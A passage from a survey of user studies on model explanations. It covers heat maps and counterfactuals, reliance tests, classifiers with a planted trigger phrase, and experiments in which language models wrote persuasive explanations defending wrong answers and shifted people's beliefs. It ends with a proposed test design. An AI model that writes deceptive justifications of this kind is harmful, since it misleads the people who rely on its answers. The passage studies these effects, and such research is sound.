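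The success with huskies did not carry over to film reviews or to photographs of foxes. LIME did raise the students' accuracy by 11 points on tables of personal data, from which a model estimated people's income. The complexity of the model's rule may therefore matter more than whether the input is an image or a text, though the studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. The husky classifier mostly follows one rule, which a few heat maps can reveal, whereas a sentiment classifier responds to thousands of words, so learning which five mattered in one review is little help in predicting how it will classify the next.

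### Deciding whether to accept an answer

A person who can predict a model's answers may still not know which of them are right. Reliance tests therefore ask people to do a task themselves, with the model's answer as advice. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) describes such a test with ImageNet photographs and 120 breeds of dog, including some adversarial examples. In addition to the classifier's output, some participants saw a heat map and others saw three similar images. These additions sometimes made people less accurate. Automatic scores that compare a heat map with the location of the object poorly predicted how well people and the classifier did together.

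For text, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether past entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had come first or last. For each of ten songs, participants saw the lyrics, artist and country, and could play a 20-second clip. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system and could change their guesses. The researchers had made up the predictions so that exactly half were right. Half of the participants also read explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These explanations were plausible but could not be faithful, because no AI system had made the predictions.

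When the system disagreed with them, participants changed their guess 8% of the time, whether or not they had read explanations. Ten of the 40 people without explanations changed at least one guess, compared with seven of the 40 with them. However, the median score on a trust questionnaire, scored from −2 to 2, was −0.55 without explanations and −0.22 with them. Only 31 people completed the questionnaire, and none of these differences between the groups is statistically significant, so the study does not establish that reported trust and reliance diverge. But it shows how researchers could conclude from a questionnaire that explanations increase trust, even when people's behaviour shows no increase.

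Most people who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the system had supposedly seen only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. The low rate of switching may be due to the procedure, since people who have committed to a guess may be reluctant to abandon it.

These two studies are hard to compare because one used real explanations of a real classifier and the other used invented ones. Spillner and colleagues cite two findings that probably apply to both media. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations improve decisions only if people know enough to recognise faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions, because people and the model tended to be wrong about the same cases.

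### Looking for a planted flaw

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what a good explanation should reveal. In the original husky experiment, many more students suspected that the classifier relied on the background after seeing LIME's explanations, but there was no placebo group, so some of them may have just looked harder the second time. Colin and colleagues' version included placebo maps, which did not help people predict the biased classifier's output, while Grad-CAM raised their accuracy by 21 points.

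Some planted flaws are harder to find. Colin and colleagues also describe a study that used artificially generated images, so the researchers knew which features biased the classifier. Participants had to identify these features. Those who saw counterfactual images or explanations based on named concepts did no better than those who saw no explanations. Of the explanations in common use, counterfactual images are the most similar to adversarial explanations, so this result is a reason not to assume that a change people can easily read also helps them understand the classifier.

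The text experiments described earlier also planted flaws, but they did not measure whether people would notice them. Ross and colleagues counted how often their planted phrase appeared in MiCE's edits, and ContextBench tests whether programs can find planted triggers. A person might miss the phrase, "It is interesting to note that", because it looks like harmless filler and the edits change many other words as well. Snow in a photograph of a wolf is easier to spot because people already know that snow is not part of the animal. The result with huskies therefore may not hold for text.

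### Misleading explanations

Other researchers have studied explanations that, unlike the invented explanations of song predictions, were meant to defend wrong answers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Roughly half of them saw only the verdict, and the rest also read a short explanation written by GPT-3. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia, but the main results in both versions concern headlines.

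A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Explanations made the errors more harmful, but the verdict alone had the larger effect.

Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content made them more persuasive. A simpler possibility is that misleading explanations had more room to change people's ratings, if those ratings were better than chance to begin with. For example, someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

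People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation in self-rated knowledge. Scores on a test of the tendency to question one's first intuition did not predict how well people resisted misleading explanations. People who trusted the AI system more were more influenced by its wrong verdicts, but the explanations did not add to this difference. People did pay some attention to the argument, since they believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict.

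*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) measured how convincing people found wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. Language models argued for the most plausible wrong answer to each question. Three people rated each answer 1, 3 or 5 before and after reading the argument.

| Explanation written by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
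| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only the one for GPT-4 is large. The "before" ratings should be about the same, since nobody had read an explanation yet, but they differ by up to 0.78 points, more than the largest increase. The raters or the conditions must therefore have varied between models, so the models should not be ranked on these numbers. The raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every explanation defended a wrong answer. Evidently, people can accept the statements in an argument as true even when its conclusion is wrong. The experiment did not include explanations of right answers, so it does not show whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

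In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI system's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and the explanation defended it. The researchers call these "adversarial explanations", but they are persuasive texts, not readable changes to an input. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers filtered out the least convincing.

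The main finding is that people trusted misleading explanations almost as much as sound ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59, but this covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they had based on the explanation. In an analysis without this restriction, the averages were 4.38 and 4.75, a modest but clear difference. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. People who notice that an explanation is misleading may well credit their own knowledge, so the restriction probably excludes many of these cases.

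The difficulty of the question mattered more. On easy questions, people trusted misleading explanations less than sound ones (an average of 3.69 versus 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted the misleading ones slightly more. They also trusted misleading explanations more in biology, medicine and health (5.10 versus 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 versus 4.98).

Fan and colleagues describe younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable. The last claim depends on how vulnerability is measured. People with high initial trust rated wrong answers 4.6 on average and right answers 5.78, so they told the two apart better than people with doctorates, whose averages were 4.31 and 4.87. The age pattern is uneven. The gap between ratings was 1.02 points for people aged 65 and over and 0.13 for one of the two youngest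 groups, but it was also small, at 0.45, for those aged 35 to 44. The differences between education levels are small.

Every answer in this experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations made people's judgement worse. It also measured only the trust people reported, and participants lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer. Danry and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of harm because it compared verdicts with and without explanations and measured how far people changed their beliefs.

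### When people rely less on wrong answers

Explanations can reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong answers. Danry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found this effect. They also describe an experiment on choosing healthy food in which people had limited access to the AI system's recommendations and so had to think for themselves. These people considered the explanations more carefully and relied too heavily on the system less often, but they found the procedure more demanding. In an earlier study by Danry and colleagues, an AI system asked questions instead of giving explanations. The questions helped people recognise logically flawed statements better than either no feedback or explanations from a system that was always right.

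The last two experiments changed how people received the advice, so they are weak evidence on whether reading an explanation is enough. But they fit the other evidence that people resist errors when they have the means and motivation to check. In Fan and colleagues' study, people distinguished sound from misleading explanations best on easy questions and when they relied on their own knowledge.

Counterfactual edits may have an advantage here because readers can check them by running the classifier, which is seldom possible with a written reason. Fan and colleagues propose that software verify each number and citation in an explanation and mark those it cannot confirm, but they did not test this. Such software would check only whether the statements are true, not whether they describe the model's reasons.

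A drop in overreliance helps only if people keep accepting right answers. If acceptance of wrong answers falls from 40% to 25% while acceptance of right answers falls from 70% to 55%, the gap is still 30 points, so people have become more suspicious but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A test for explanations of text models

The following design combines prediction, reliance and a planted flaw with both placebo and misleading explanations, which none of the experiments above does. It draws on their methods but is not a published protocol.

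1. Train three versions of a classifier for long documents. One is accurate, and one is clearly less accurate. The third is as accurate as the first on ordinary documents, but has learned to associate a planted phrase with one label.
2. Assign each participant at random to one version and one of four conditions. The participant sees no explanations, sound ones from the method under test, placebos, or misleading ones. The placebos come from the same method but explain an unrelated classifier that gave the same answer. The misleading ones defend the answer, right or wrong, and never mention the planted phrase.
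3. Have participants study 16 documents with the classifier's answers and, except in the first condition, explanations.
4. Without showing explanations, have them predict the classifier's answers to new documents. The classifier should be wrong about half of these. For the flawed version, include pairs of documents that differ only in the planted phrase.
5. Show further documents with answers and explanations, and have participants accept or reject each answer. Pay them for good decisions and deduct money for bad ones, so that they take a risk.
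6. Ask what they think the classifier relies on, and how much they trust it.
7. Tell participants afterwards that some explanations were misleading, as Danry and colleagues did.

In step 5, half of the participants should give their own answer before they see the classifier's, because people who have committed to an answer may be unwilling to switch. In step 6, some participants get a version without the flaw, which measures how often people report a flaw that isn't there. The less accurate version provides the change in reliability that Jacovi and colleagues' definition requires, and the test compares separate groups of people instead of measuring the same people repeatedly.

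| Measure | Result in favour of the method | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new answers | Sound explanations help more than placebos | They help no more than placebos |
| Accepting answers | The gap between right and wrong answers is wider than without explanations | Acceptance rises, but the gap stays the same or narrows |
| Finding the flaw | More people name the phrase than with placebos, with few false alarms | People miss it, or report flaws in the unflawed versions just as often |
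| Trust in the two unflawed versions | Trust differs more between them than it does without explanations | Explanations raise trust in both equally |

A method could do well on prediction without widening the gap in acceptance. It would then be useful to developers looking for faults, but not to people who have to judge single answers in an unfamiliar subject. High ratings in step 6 should count in the method's favour only if another measure also improves.

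The misleading condition tests readers more than it tests the method. If people accept as many wrong answers with misleading explanations as with sound ones, the sound explanations may still be accurate. But readers cannot tell the two kinds apart, so they need some other assurance that an explanation came from the method.

A result that shows no difference counts against a method only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. Hase and Bansal had about 180 to 320 responses per method for text, which gave margins of error of roughly 10 points. Halving the margin takes about four times as many responses, or 700 to 1,300 per method, and comparing separate groups of people takes even more. The researchers should decide beforehand what improvement would be worthwhile, for example 5 points. If the result, with its margin of error, rules out an improvement that large, they can conclude that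 the method does not help enough on this task.
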